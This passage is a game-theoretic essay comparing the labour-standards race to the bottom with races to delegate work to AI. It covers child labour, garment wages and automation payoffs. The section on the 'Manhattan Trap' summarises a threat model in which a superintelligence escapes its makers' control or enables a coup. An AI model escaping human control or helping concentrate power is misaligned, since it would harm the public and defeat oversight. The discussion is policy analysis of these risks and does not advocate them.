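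Suppose a player is 90 per cent sure that each of the others will cooperate, and their choices are independent. In a pair, 90 per cent is well above the 50 per cent that Hyde's payoffs require. In a group of six, the chance that all five others cooperate is 0.9^5, or 59 per cent. In a group of 15, it is only 23 per cent.

Encouragement made little difference. Weber, Camerer and colleagues introduced leaders who urged their groups to choose the best outcome, and pairs still succeeded while groups of nine or ten still failed. The pairs nonetheless credited their leaders, and the large groups blamed theirs. Hyde mentions one possible exception, an experiment by Bohnet and Cooter in which players moved to a better equilibrium after learning that the low payoff was a "penalty".

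Hyde concludes that a convention open to every country will probably not raise standards by itself, but that agreements between two or a few countries might. International Labour Organization (ILO) conventions can give these smaller negotiations a common reference point. He would also like the ILO to build trust on less controversial subjects first. For example, technical experts could list the twenty or thirty most dangerous substances and processes in use each year, and countries could commit to eliminating them.

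The experiments show how people play a stag hunt when a researcher has set the payoffs, but they cannot show that labour standards are a stag hunt. Hyde also cites a study by Chau and Kanbur of four ILO conventions, which found that countries tend to ratify a convention once similar countries have done so. We would expect this if governments were waiting for assurance. But ratifying a convention commits a government to little if nobody enforces it, and governments may just be copying their neighbours.

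Relying on pairs is also a problem because an agreement between India and Pakistan would leave both exposed to competition from Bangladesh. An agreement between Bangladesh and the United States would provide even less assurance, because those two countries don't compete for the same factories. Hyde partly recognises this when he argues that labour standards should mainly be pacts among countries at similar levels of development, whereas rich countries dominate the institutions that now write them.

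He gives a more promising example, the 2021 International Accord for Health and Safety in the Textile and Garment Industry, which clothing brands and global unions signed. It grew out of an earlier agreement on building safety in Bangladesh and commits the signatories to applying the same terms in at least one other country. Bangladesh therefore has some assurance that it won't lose orders by enforcing the rules, although one additional country is a small part of its competition.

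### Mill's families

Hyde finds an early statement of his argument in a January 1832 newspaper article by the philosopher John Stuart Mill, which appears in Mill's *Newspaper Writings*. Mill was responding to flax spinners in Dundee who wanted a legal limit on children's working hours. He described cases in which everyone would gain if everyone followed a rule, but no individual has an interest in following it "unless he has some security that all others will do so too".

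That sounds like an assurance game, but Mill's next example is a prisoners' dilemma. If all working families kept wives and children out of the factories, labour would become scarce, and wages would rise until a man alone earned what his whole family had earned before. Any family that then sent them back would earn the higher wage for every member who worked.

Suppose a man earns 10 shillings, his wife and children earn another 10, and his wage rises to 20 if every family follows the rule. If a family values keeping its children out of the factory at 5 shillings, then R is 25, P is 20 and S is 15. A family that breaks the rule while others follow it earns 40, so T is 40. A family is more tempted to break the rule when it is sure that others will follow it, because breaking it gains the family 15 shillings if they do and only 5 if they don't. Mill accordingly compared the rule to a law against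 theft and called for punishing anyone who broke it.

### Whether the child-labour example is a stag hunt

Hyde's own example has the same difficulty. Suppose the three countries compete for foreign investment worth 30. They share it equally if they all have the same rules, but if only some of them allow child labour, those countries get all of it. A country that sends its children to school also gains the value of their schooling. The type of game then depends on how large that value is:

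| Value of schooling to a country | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30 | 15 | 10 | 5 | Prisoners' dilemma |
| 15 | 30 | 25 | 10 | 15 | Chicken |
| 25 | 30 | 35 | 10 | 25 | Harmony |
| 25 if all three ban child labour, 5 if one does so alone | 30 | 35 | 10 | 5 | Assurance game |

If schooling is worth the same whatever rival countries do, no value for it makes this an assurance game. Schooling would have to be worth more than 20 for R to exceed T, and less than 10 for P to exceed S. This is because a country that lets children work gains 20 in investment if its rivals have banned child labour but only 10 if they haven't, whereas in an assurance game defecting has to be more attractive when others defect.

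The last row meets this condition because schooling is worth much more when all three countries provide it. Hyde doesn't explain why. He says education builds skills and attracts better investment, but Bangladesh would seem to gain both even if Pakistani children stayed in the workshops. Perhaps better investors judge South Asia as a region and stay away until all three countries have changed.

Another possibility is that governments mind losing jobs more than they value gaining them. Suppose schooling is worth 25, and a government weighs a loss of 10 in existing investment as heavily as a gain of 30. It will keep a ban on child labour if its neighbours do, because the extra investment it could win by lifting the ban is worth only 20. It will not ban child labour alone, because the loss would count as 30. This is an assurance game, and a finance minister who would be blamed for factory closures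 could plausibly weigh the payoffs this way.

Hyde concedes in a note that his model may not fit some countries, such as one so poor that its people would starve before the benefits of cooperation arrived. He says that which game describes reality is an empirical question. His note is about countries that gain nothing from mutual restraint, but whether T exceeds R is also an empirical question. If the investment that a lone defector captures is worth more than mutual restraint, and the other payoffs keep their order, the game is a prisoners' dilemma.

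The evidence Hyde cites suggests that countries gain little investment from low labour standards. According to his review, no study had found that low standards attract more foreign investment or make exports more competitive, and one found less foreign investment in countries with more child labour. He accepts that some investors look for low standards, but he thinks they offer a country little. By 2022, Hyde had gone further, writing that child labour, forced labour and unsafe factories do not attract foreign investment at all. He thinks they persist because governments fear a short-term disadvantage or are too weak to confront the people who profit.

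This supports the claim that R > T but weakens the claim that P > S. If child labour attracts no investment, a country that bans it alone has none to lose. In Hyde's model, the investment must be large enough that governments fear losing it, but too small to tempt them to allow child labour when others ban it. The weight he gives to short-term losses could explain this, but so could governments being wrong about what investors want. If they are wrong, showing them the evidence might do as much good as a treaty.

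### The Manhattan Trap

People who want the United States to race for superintelligence assume that it would give a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman adopt this assumption and ask what else follows from it. They also assume that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. For the advantage to be decisive, the system would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, since a rival that could still retaliate would not be defenceless.

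A rival that expected to lose its deterrent would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories, in the hope of keeping the war limited. Secrecy would not offer much protection. If the rival could steal the research, the lead would disappear, and if it could not, it would have more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman see three ways in which a state could race without a serious risk of war:

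- its rivals don't realise what superintelligence could do, in which case there is no race to win
- it hides the project, which they consider unlikely because of the energy, buildings and staff required
- its rivals believe they can win, which means a race so close that nobody has time for safety

The other two dangers would remain even without a war. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be too powerful for its makers to stop if they lost control of it. It would probably have improved very quickly, leaving them little time to develop ways to control it. If they kept control, the few people in charge would have the same advantage over their own country as over its enemies. That would make a coup much easier, and a project built quickly and in secret would have had little democratic oversight.

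These dangers are relevant to Dasdan's claim that a state could do well by racing alone. Even if that state used the extra time to make its system safe, it would be the most likely target of an attack, because a rival that had held back could no longer hope to win the race and would have no option but force. Power would be about as concentrated whether or not anyone else was racing.

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the result with these payoffs, with A's first:

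| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

In their own table, the payoff pairs for one-sided racing appear the other way round. That fits their argument only if the column player's payoff comes first. If the row player's payoff came first, as is usual, a state would do better to hold back whatever its rival did, and this would be a harmony game, not an assurance game.

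With R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do so. This is why Katzke and Futerman believe that even far from perfect inspections could be enough. They also say that their analysis holds if states only mildly prefer restraint. The game would still be an assurance game, but if R were 2.1, the threshold would be 91 per cent and the inspections would have to be very good.

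Another of their examples implies a threshold closer to the second figure. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build it instead. China would then either lose control or dominate the United States, and the United States considers these equally bad. It therefore builds the system, despite the risk to humanity. On these assumptions, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too. The risks of war and of a coup would lower that figure. If all the dangers of building came to 40 per cent, the United States would need to be only 60 per cent sure.

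### Leaders who don't believe in the danger

Katzke and Futerman's argument is hard to reject if one accepts all their assumptions. But a leader might believe that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage and still think that the country's own engineers could control it, or that a rival would threaten an attack without carrying it out. A president who expected to command the system might not see the concentration of power as a loss. A government might want superintelligence mainly for economic growth, in which case the argument about nuclear deterrence is much less relevant.

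*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats the trust dilemma as one of four possible results. In its model, two states each decide whether to race to superintelligence or pause, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If states consider a loss of control bad enough, both pause whatever the other does. If they are much less worried, both race. Between these extremes, the states may face a trust dilemma, or the leading state may pause while the one behind races to overtake it. The states are most tempted to race when they are almost level.

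Roussel and colleagues emphasise that states act on perceived rather than actual danger. In May 2026 they thought the conditions for a moratorium were still limited but improving. Their evidence includes open letters from researchers and a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. But neither is much evidence of what a head of government would believe when deciding whether to race.

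*The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven based on the same paper, interprets current investment and rhetoric as signs that the major powers still expect the benefits of racing to outweigh the costs. That may be right, but leaders who feared superintelligence and distrusted their rivals would also invest heavily, since racing is the best response to a racing rival in an assurance game too. The difference matters for policy because inspections could reassure leaders who are afraid of being left behind, but wouldn't give leaders who don't think superintelligence is dangerous a reason to stop racing.

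### Back to the wholesaler and the ministry

Hyde's countries hold back because high standards will make them richer in the long run, while Katzke and Futerman's states do so because racing may destroy them. Hyde's reason is more plausible for the grocery wholesaler. Experienced buyers know their suppliers, notice when the software has ordered ten times too much, and can take over when it fails. But if these advantages are worth more than the buyers cost, the wholesaler should keep its buyers whatever its rivals do, whereas in an assurance game they would be worth keeping only as long as other firms kept theirs.

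This could happen if a buyer's usefulness depends on having someone to talk to. A buyer who can call a supplier's salesperson may be able to negotiate an early delivery or a share of scarce stock. If suppliers replace their sales staff with automated systems, the buyer can only fill in forms, and does so more slowly than software. The wholesaler would then have a reason to keep human buyers only while its suppliers kept human salespeople. But this is a coordination problem between trading partners, so an agreement among rival wholesalers would not solve it.

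Training is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, like that of Mill's families, than to an assurance game, like that of Rousseau's hunters. If every wholesaler trains junior buyers, they can all hire from a pool of experienced ones. But a firm that automates its junior jobs saves the cost of training and can still hire from the pool.

Katzke and Futerman's reason hardly applies to the wholesaler. No rival will attack it, and a bad order would lose money but not threaten the country. The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could be a catastrophe, but a single wholesaler would suffer almost none of the harm from its own decision and would keep all of the saving. The danger therefore reduces P much more than T, as in a prisoners' dilemma. A superintelligence project, by contrast, could ruin the state that builds it even if nobody else is building one.

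The defence ministry falls somewhere in between. If its software mistakenly reports an attack, its own country may start a war by accident and would then suffer much of the harm. The value of speed also depends on the rival. A commander can spend an hour checking a report if the other side also takes an hour, but perhaps not if the other side responds within a minute. Human judgement is therefore more valuable when both sides keep it, a kind of dependence that Hyde's child-labour example lacked. If the risk of an accidental war outweighs the advantage of being faster than a slow rival, this is an assurance game. A ministry that expected its speed to bring a quick victory would have the payoffs of a prisoners' dilemma.

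Even if AI delegation is an assurance game, each ministry would need to know that the other was holding back. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Coe and Vaynman on why arms control is rare. Inspections have to show that a state is complying without revealing so much that they endanger its security. To confirm that an officer reads and questions each intelligence report before it reaches the commander, inspectors would have to see how the ministry gathers and uses its intelligence, which no ministry is likely to show a rival.

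## The case that one course pays whatever rivals do

On the third view of the two races, a player's best choice doesn't depend on what its rivals do. A country gains by protecting its workers even if its neighbours do not protect theirs, and a firm gains by delegating to AI even if its competitors keep their staff. If so, neither race is mainly a coordination problem, and inspections and promises would not help, because they help only players whose best choice depends on what their rivals do. The two races would also have opposite outcomes, with countries protecting workers and firms delegating to AI.

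### Standards that pay for themselves

The labour half of this view is about productivity. Deakin and Wilkinson (1996), in *Labour standards*, argue that a successful economy needs decent wages, decent conditions and employment laws in line with the best abroad. They thought Britain could not compete with the "Asian Tiger" economies by offering low wages and no rights at work. *Renorming Labour Law* (Tucker, 2010) reviews the more general argument of their later book, *The Law of the Labour Market*, that labour law helps to create a working market instead of holding one back. Sick pay, maternity pay and a minimum income, for example, let people take part in the market more freely and use more of their abilities.

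The legal scholar Brian Langille makes a similar argument about the ILO. The preamble to its constitution contains the founders' warning about nations that fail to adopt humane conditions, but also the idea that lasting peace depends on social justice. Langille thinks the ILO should build on the second idea, because its enforcement powers are too weak to stop a race to the bottom. Following Amartya Sen, he denies that a country has to choose between social justice and economic success. On this view, a state that protects its workers is pursuing its own interest, and the ILO's job is to help it see this.

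If they are right, R > T and S > P, which is the harmony game. But that leaves Heintz's question of why employers don't adopt such standards without a law. *The Race to the Bottom Revisited* (Menashe 2020) discusses one answer, the sociologist Wolfgang Streeck's idea that a law can act as a "beneficial constraint". An employer who cannot compete by cutting pay has to find ways to make workers more productive, which may be better in the long run than what the employer would have chosen.

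Another answer is that some employers have enough power over wages to gain by hiring too few people. Martin and Maskus (1999), in *Core Labor Standards and Competitiveness*, analyse this case. Suppose a factory is the only large employer in a district, and each worker adds 20 to its revenue. It can attract one worker at a wage of 2, two at a wage of 4, and so on, but it has to pay everyone the same. It stops at five workers and a wage of 10, because a sixth would add 20 to revenue and 22 to the wage bill. If a law or a union then sets the wage at 14, the factory can no longer hold pay down by hiring fewer people. It hires seven:

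| | Factory sets the wage | Wage of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 5 | 7 |
| Revenue | 100 | 140 |
| Wages | 50 | 98 |
| Profit | 50 | 42 |

The country is 14 better off even after subtracting the 12 and 14 that the two new workers could have earned elsewhere. This gain doesn't depend on other countries' standards, unless those standards change the price the factory gets for its goods. The gain could not arise in Im and McLaren's model, where employers compete for workers from the start.

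Martin and Maskus conclude that rich countries are usually wrong to complain that weak labour rights give poor countries an unfair advantage. Better rights would make this factory export more. A tariff meant to punish the factory for low wages would lower them further. If the tariff cut the revenue from each worker to 16, the factory would employ four people at a wage of 8. Martin and Maskus accept one exception, where employers already compete for workers and a union pushes wages above the competitive level. The union then reduces employment and output, so a country could gain by suppressing it. They think this case is rare in competitive export industries, because unions there are more likely to raise productivity.

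Bhattacharya and Sen (2021), in *Labour policy and multinational firms*, reach harmony by a different route. In their model, one firm needs a different kind of labour from each of two countries, such as miners from one and car assembly workers from the other. Each government sets a wage and wants its workers to earn as much as possible. Suppose the firm has 1,200 to spend and needs an hour of mining for every hour of assembly. It will go elsewhere if either costs more than 8 an hour, and workers whom it doesn't hire earn 3 an hour in other jobs. The table shows how much country A's workers gain in total over those other jobs:

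| | B sets a wage of 8 | B sets a wage of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **A sets a wage of 8** | 375 | 500 |
| **A sets a wage of 4** | 100 | 150 |

A does better with the higher wage whatever B does. Bhattacharya and Sen show that this holds whenever a higher wage in one country leads the firm to buy less labour from both. If the firm can switch from one country's labour to the other's, a government's best wage may depend on its rival's, but the best wage never falls to the minimum.

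These results depend on the generous assumptions that the firm spends a fixed amount on labour however high wages go and that each country supplies something the other doesn't. The second assumption fails when India, Pakistan and Bangladesh all offer to stitch the same footballs, and their position is then much weaker.

The evidence that stronger labour laws raise productivity is encouraging but not decisive. The Centre for Business Research at Cambridge coded changes in the labour laws of 117 countries between 1970 and 2013. Studies using this index, summarised by Menashe, found that in some countries limits on working time went with higher productivity and lower unemployment, and stricter dismissal rules went with higher productivity. The latest study covers countries with 95 per cent of world output and links stronger worker protection to rising employment. But these are correlations,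 and countries with healthy economies may find it easier to pass such laws. The benefits appear more clearly over the long run, and they are most likely where governments enforce the law and people accept it as legitimate.

A government that faces an election next year may therefore see the costs of a new standard before its benefits. Menashe still regards labour standards as a collective action problem, and cites Deakin and Wilkinson's own earlier article, *Rights vs Efficiency?* (1994), for the point that open markets put pressure on countries to lower their standards. One can believe both that good standards benefit a country and that governments feel pressure to abandon them.

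### Low standards and low wages

Hyde argued more narrowly in *The International Labor Organization in the Stag Hunt for Global Labor Rights* (2009) that most very low labour standards give countries no comparative advantage. (A country has a comparative advantage in the goods it can make while giving up relatively little other production.) He advised the ILO to concentrate on these standards and spend less effort on practices that do bring an advantage, because countries resist giving those up.

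Hyde's later work attributes Bangladesh's rise to the world's second-largest garment exporter solely to its low wages, which are about a quarter of China's. Its garment exports grew from $12,000 in 1978 to around $20 billion a year. A rule that raised its wages generally would cost it a great deal, but he sees no such advantage in its unsafe buildings or child labour. He cites Distelhorst and Locke, who found that retailers and clothing labels in rich countries are more likely to buy from suppliers that comply with labour codes.

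If he is right about these practices, his claim supports harmony better than it supports his own stag hunt, since a country that ended them on its own would lose no orders.

In *Comment on Alan Hyde*, Davidov (2009) replies that child labour can give a developing country a comparative advantage in some cases. As Tucker explains it, children are cheap to employ, and lower labour costs may attract foreign investors. This makes Hyde's distinction between low standards and low wages less clear, because a ban on child labour takes the cheapest workers out of the market. Hyde's evidence on investment doesn't settle the matter, because a country with widespread child labour may attract little investment overall and still win orders in one industry, such as hand-stitched footballs, where small fingers and low pay matter more than schooling. Hyde's "most" and Davidov's "some" could both be true if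 there is harmony in most industries and a prisoners' dilemma in a few.

Davidov also objects that Hyde's approach would leave very little international labour law, because it accepts market failure as the only justification. Tucker gives the example of freedom of association, the right to form and join unions. Hyde accepts that a country might gain a competitive advantage by repressing unions, so his approach would not justify protecting this right internationally. Martin and Maskus's argument would justify protecting it in most cases, because they expect repression to make an economy less efficient.

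### Employers and workers in the same country

Tucker's main objection is that Hyde, and Deakin and Wilkinson, say too little about the conflict between employers and workers within each country. In the factory example above, a wage of 14 makes the country richer but reduces the owner's profit from 50 to 42. The owner therefore has reason to oppose the law, even though it corrects a market failure.

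According to Tucker, employers have usually been better off when workers are unorganised and compete with one another for jobs, so a law that helps workers organise will meet as much resistance as one that openly redistributes income. He also suspects that unsafe work brings some advantage. When Canadian politicians proposed factory laws in the 1880s, manufacturers protested that their young industries could not survive under British and American rules. Their protest shows what they expected to lose, although they may have exaggerated, and Canada as a whole could still have gained.

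Tucker prefers an account by the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, in which the game between employers and workers depends on how well organised the workers are. If workers are weak, employers impose their terms. If they are somewhat stronger, the two sides fight, and each gains at the other's expense. If they are stronger still, they may be able to offer employers something in return, and the game becomes a repeated prisoners' dilemma with room for compromise. Wright thinks an assurance game is possible but unlikely, because employers would generally prefer not to have to make concessions at all. If workers became strong enough to control investment, employers would resist again.

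In Tucker's example of a compromise, firms also escaped a race to the bottom. In the 1930s several Canadian provinces allowed a union and the major employers in an industry to have their collective agreement extended to every firm in the region. This protected workers from competing against lower wages elsewhere in the industry, and established firms from newcomers who paid less. The system lasted many years in clothing manufacture. It has since broken down in industries exposed to global competition, where a local union cannot stop foreign firms from undercutting local ones.

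His objection matters for the game between countries because governments may listen more to employers than to workers. Bhattacharya and Sen concede that the race to the bottom can return in their model if governments give enough weight to the firm's profit. In the factory example, a government that counted only profit would get 50 without the law and 42 with it, whatever other countries did. Its dominant strategy would be not to pass the law, and it would gain nothing from an international agreement, as in deadlock. A government that also counted wages would have passing the law as its dominant strategy and would do so without an agreement.

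### Ten firms and the price of AI

The question of whose gains to count also arises when firms delegate work to AI. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, a firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving but shares the resulting loss of sales with its rivals. For example, an industry might have ten firms, with every task equally easy to automate. Workers spend half their income on the industry's product, and those who lose their jobs recover 30 per cent of their wages. If the wage is 1, each automated task costs the industry 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 in sales, and the firm that automated it bears a tenth of that, 0.035.

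The paper does not give the payoffs below. They follow from putting these numbers into its profit formula, and they show what owners gain or lose per task compared with a world in which nobody automates:

| Cost of AI per task | T | R | P | S | Game among owners |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | −0.015 | 0 | −0.33 | −0.315 | Harmony |
| 0.8 | 0.165 | 0 | −0.15 | −0.315 | Prisoners' dilemma |
| 0.3 | 0.665 | 0 | 0.35 | −0.315 | Deadlock |

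When AI costs 0.8, a firm saves 0.2 by automating. This is more than the 0.035 it loses as a result of its own decision, but less than the 0.35 it loses when all ten firms automate.

When AI costs 0.3, the saving rises to 0.7. A firm now gains 0.665 by automating alone, and 0.35 if everyone automates. Automating is still dominant, but the owners no longer regret the result and would reject even a perfectly enforceable agreement to keep their workers.

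With these numbers, the game is harmony when AI costs more than 0.965, a prisoners' dilemma between 0.65 and 0.965, and deadlock below 0.65. It is never an assurance game, because a firm gains the same amount from automating whether or not its rivals do.

Each displaced worker loses 0.7 of a wage, however cheap AI becomes. When AI costs 0.3, the owners no longer lose collectively, but gain 0.35 per task. The workers still lose 0.7, so the two groups together are 0.35 worse off.

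Other buyers may gain enough to offset this loss, since they save the 0.35 per task that the industry loses in sales. If the displaced workers recover income through new jobs rather than benefits, the gains and losses sum to zero when AI costs 0.3. Cheaper AI would produce a net gain, but the workers would still bear the loss unless somebody compensated them.

The automation tax that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose, here 0.315 per task, would also have a different effect in deadlock. When AI costs 0.8, the tax is enough to make firms keep their workers. When AI costs 0.3, a firm still gains 0.35 by automating after it pays the tax, so all ten automate, and the government collects a little under half of what each displaced worker loses. To keep people in these jobs, a government would need a higher tax and would have to justify it by the workers' interests, since the owners would no longer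 benefit from it.

### When higher stakes remove the dilemma

A bigger gain from automating can remove this kind of trap by turning a prisoners' dilemma into deadlock. When the cost of AI falls from 0.8 to 0.3, T and P both rise by 0.5, so each firm has a stronger reason to automate and the owners have less reason to wish they had all held back.

This depends on where the gain comes from. A firm that automates keeps its savings on wages when its rivals automate too, but it stops winning customers through speed once they are equally fast. Suppose that, with AI at 0.8, a firm that automates alone also takes customers worth 0.2 per task from the other nine. Nobody wins customers when everybody automates, so P stays at −0.15 while T rises from 0.165 to 0.365, which deepens the dilemma.

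The investment in the child-labour example works in much the same way. If the three countries share a fixed amount, doubling it lets a lone defector gain much more, but adds the same to each country's share whether they all defect or all show restraint. Cheap AI differs from cheap child labour because it can reduce every firm's cost of doing the work at once, whereas the countries are mostly dividing up orders that somebody would have placed anyway.

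A grocery wholesaler gets both kinds of gain from automated ordering. It saves its buyers' salaries, and it may win shops from slower competitors. A defence ministry that delegates to make faster decisions gets mainly the second kind, since its speed is valuable largely because its rival is slower. The argument that higher stakes lead to deadlock therefore applies better to the wholesaler than to the ministry.

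Even wholesalers can face a dilemma over how much to automate if some tasks are harder to automate than others. Suppose AI costs 0.3, and the extra cost of fitting it into the work rises steadily from nothing for the easiest task to a full wage for the hardest. Each of the ten firms then automates 66.5 per cent of its tasks, but if they decided together, they would stop at 35 per cent. A firm's average profit per task rises by about 0.01 when the firms decide separately and 0.06 when they decide together. The owners would therefore reject a ban on automation but welcome a cap. In this example, they would no longer want the cap either if the extra cost for the hardest task were 0.35 of a wage or less.

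### If firms overestimate the gains

The best reply to the deadlock argument is that firms and states may overrate what delegation will bring them. The wholesaler's 0.3 may be the price of the software alone. Somebody also has to check its orders, correct its mistakes and deal with offended suppliers. If these costs bring the true figure to 0.8, the owners are in a prisoners' dilemma but think they are in deadlock. They would automate in either case, so the mistake doesn't show in their behaviour, but it leads them to oppose a tax or a binding agreement that would make them richer.

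If the true figure is 0.98, automating loses money whatever rivals do. The mistake is then more costly but easier to correct, because a firm that kept accurate accounts would stop automating without any agreement. Better information could replace a treaty, as it could for governments that wrongly believe child labour attracts investors.

There are reasons to expect such mistakes. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, whose work Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite, worry about "so-so" automation, which displaces workers without raising productivity much. Firms may also misread the experience of early adopters. In the layoff model, firms foresee that their gains in market share will cancel out once all of them automate, which is called the Red Queen effect. A real company might see a competitor win customers with an AI system, expect to win as many itself, and buy the system when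 everyone else is buying it too. A ministry that buys faster software to get ahead of a rival could make the same error.

Competition ought to correct some of this, since a wholesaler that wrongly dismissed its buyers should lose money to one that kept them. But if all the wholesalers make the mistake at about the same time, none of them will have a rival that kept its buyers to compare itself with. They may also find the mistake hard to reverse, because the experienced buyers will have found other work and nobody will have trained new ones.

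The reply weakens as AI improves. A firm's estimate of its costs may be too low today but right in a few years, if the software gets cheaper and makes fewer errors. With the numbers above, the owners would still have a reason to hold back together only if the true cost stayed above 0.65 of a wage. Even a firm that greatly overrates AI could be in deadlock if the real saving is large enough.

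## Economic stakes: what cutting protections saved and what delegation offers

The more a player would gain by defecting, the more it is tempted to defect, and with AI a large enough saving can turn a prisoners' dilemma into deadlock. We can compare the gains in the two races by their effect on unit cost, the cost of producing one shirt, one delivery or one piece of software.

Suppose labour makes up 20 per cent of a product's unit cost. A standard that adds 10 per cent to labour cost adds 2 per cent to unit cost, so producers save about 2 per cent if their government abolishes it. If a firm instead hands half of its labour to an AI system that does the same work for 70 per cent less, its unit cost falls by 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.7, or 7 per cent. Labour savings can't exceed 20 per cent of unit cost with either method, but AI can get closer to that limit because an employer that cuts protections still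 has to pay people enough to turn up. An AI system may also help the firm make more or better goods, and the wage bill doesn't limit those gains.

How much a firm saves by cutting labour costs depends as much on labour's share of unit cost as on the percentage saved. If buyers' salaries are 1 per cent of a grocery wholesaler's costs, replacing half of the buyers with software at a 70 per cent saving cuts unit cost by only 0.35 per cent. If groceries are 85 per cent of its costs, software that bought the same stock for 1 per cent less would cut unit cost by 0.85 per cent, more than twice as much.

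### The wages in a two-dollar T-shirt

Clothing is a good industry for measuring the cost of labour standards, because sewing takes many workers and buyers can move their orders between countries. *Squeezed Dry* (Hachfeld and Eckerlein, 2026), a report for the Swiss campaign group Public Eye, breaks down the price of a basic cotton T-shirt that leaves a Bangladeshi factory for $2.00. Materials cost $1.30, the sewing workers' wages come to 24 cents, and the factory makes 6 cents in profit. The breakdown is an illustration based on earlier research. Managers and merchandisers in Bangladesh said its structure was broadly accurate, though most said they don't calculate wages separately from energy and overheads.

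Wages are therefore 12 per cent of the price and, because the profit is so small, nearly the same share of unit cost. If wages fell by a tenth, the shirt would cost 2.4 cents less, or 1.2 per cent. If the workers were paid nothing, it would cost 12 per cent less. These figures leave out the wages for spinning, knitting and dyeing the cotton, which are part of the fabric price, so a country that handles every stage could save somewhat more.

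A saving of only 2.4 cents is 40 per cent of the factory's profit. Freeman (1998), in *What Role for Labor Standards in the Global Economy?*, imagines a clothing executive whose new supplier mistreats its workers and charges five cents less per shirt, which saves $1 million on 20 million shirts. Freeman expects the executive to accept the arrangement unless someone outside the firm applies pressure.

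A country can also save by not raising a standard, and the cost it avoids can be larger than its current wage bill. Bangladesh's minimum wage is 12,500 taka a month, or about $105. Estimates of a living wage, enough for a decent standard of living for workers and their families, range from 30,459 to 53,829 taka, mostly because they are based on different numbers of earners per household. If the workers who sew the T-shirt now earn the minimum and don't become more productive, the lower living wage would add 34 cents, or 17 per cent, to its price, and the higher one would add 79 cents, or 40 per cent. A factory that makes a profit of 6 cents on the shirt could not absorb either increase.

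Factories can offset part of a wage rise by making people work faster. In 2023 Bangladesh raised its minimum wage by 56 per cent, from 8,000 taka to the present level. One merchandiser told Hachfeld and Eckerlein that workers who used to produce 200 T-shirts an hour now had to produce 250. A speed-up of that size would limit the increase in labour cost per shirt to 25 per cent.

Tripling the sewing workers' wages would add 48 cents to the cost of a garment, which is 24 per cent of the factory price but only 2.4 per cent of a $20 retail price, provided nobody in between adds a percentage mark-up. Pollin, Burns and Heintz (2004), in *Global apparel production and sweatshop labour*, measured labour's share of garment costs in the United States and Mexico. They concluded that substantial wage rises would need only small increases in retail prices, well within what American consumers tell pollsters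 they would pay. In a 1995 survey that Freeman cites, 84 per cent of Americans said they would pay $1 more for a $20 garment if they knew it came from a legitimate workshop.

People may be less generous in a shop than in a survey. Freeman also points out that shoppers cannot see how a shirt's makers were treated, and that a firm with bad conditions will not advertise them. An exporting country therefore has to worry about a 24 per cent difference in the factory price, even though many shoppers might willingly pay the difference.

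### Whether low wages won the orders

Bangladesh's rise suggests that cheaper labour brings in business. The country supplied 15 per cent of the European Union's cotton T-shirt imports by value in 2001 and 46 per cent in 2025, while Turkey's share fell from 19 to 7 per cent. Several of Hachfeld and Eckerlein's interviewees gave low wages as one of the main reasons for Bangladesh's low prices. When Chinese wages rose, buyers also moved orders to cheaper areas inside China and abroad, according to the Worker Rights Consortium's *WRC Report on Global Wage Trends for Garment Workers*.

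The competition between China and Mexico is harder to explain by wages. In *The China Road*, Robinson (2010) gives the example of a man's shirt that cost $4.45 to make in Mexico in 1997, including about 50 cents in wages. Chinese wages were about a fifth of Mexican ones, so the same shirt would have cost 40 cents less to make in China, a saving of 9 per cent. Yet between 1989 and 1998 Mexico's share of American clothing imports quadrupled while China's rose by one percentage point. Over the next ten years the wage gap narrowed, but China's share grew from 13 to 34 per cent and Mexico's fell from 13 to 6 per cent.

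The fall of the peso between 2000 and 2010 should also have helped Mexico. Robinson calculates that it would have reduced the shirt's cost by $1.47, nearly four times the saving from Chinese wages, if costs in pesos had not changed. He attributes China's success mainly to skilled workers, good infrastructure and clusters of suppliers.

His argument has two weaknesses. A cheaper peso doesn't reduce the price of imported cotton, so $1.47 is probably too high. And until 2005 quotas limited how much clothing China could sell to the United States. Robinson replies that lifting the quotas gave China nothing that Mexico didn't already have, but their removal may have given China its first real chance to exploit its lower wages. His figures still show that a saving of 9 per cent was not enough on its own to win the market.

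Higher productivity can outweigh a wage difference. Michigan Public (2013) described a sewing line in Bangladesh where 32 people made about 80 T-shirts an hour, and one in Colombia where eight people made about 140. Each worker therefore made about 2.5 shirts an hour in Bangladesh and 17.5 in Colombia, so the Colombian workers could earn seven times as much without making the sewing more expensive. The comparison is rough because the Bangladeshi workers were adding a few more details to each shirt.

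Mexico seems to have gained little from falling wages. The Center for American Progress (2013) reports that garment workers' real wages there fell by 28.9 per cent between 2001 and 2011. A cut of that size would save 14 cents on Robinson's shirt, or about 3 per cent of its unit cost. Mexico was losing market share in the United States during most of that period, although it might have lost more if wages had not fallen.

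Heintz found that clothing employment in 59 countries grew faster between 1982 and 1996 where initial wages were low. Each additional $1,000 in the initial annual wage was associated with employment growth about 1.25 percentage points slower per year. But when he compared changes in wages with changes in employment in 52 countries, he found no clear relationship. Pollin and colleagues also found no consistent trade-off between the two.

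These results are consistent if a country's poverty attracts buyers more than its government's decisions do. A poor country has low wages whether or not it weakens its labour laws. It may therefore win orders without defecting, and may keep them while gradually raising its standards as it grows richer.

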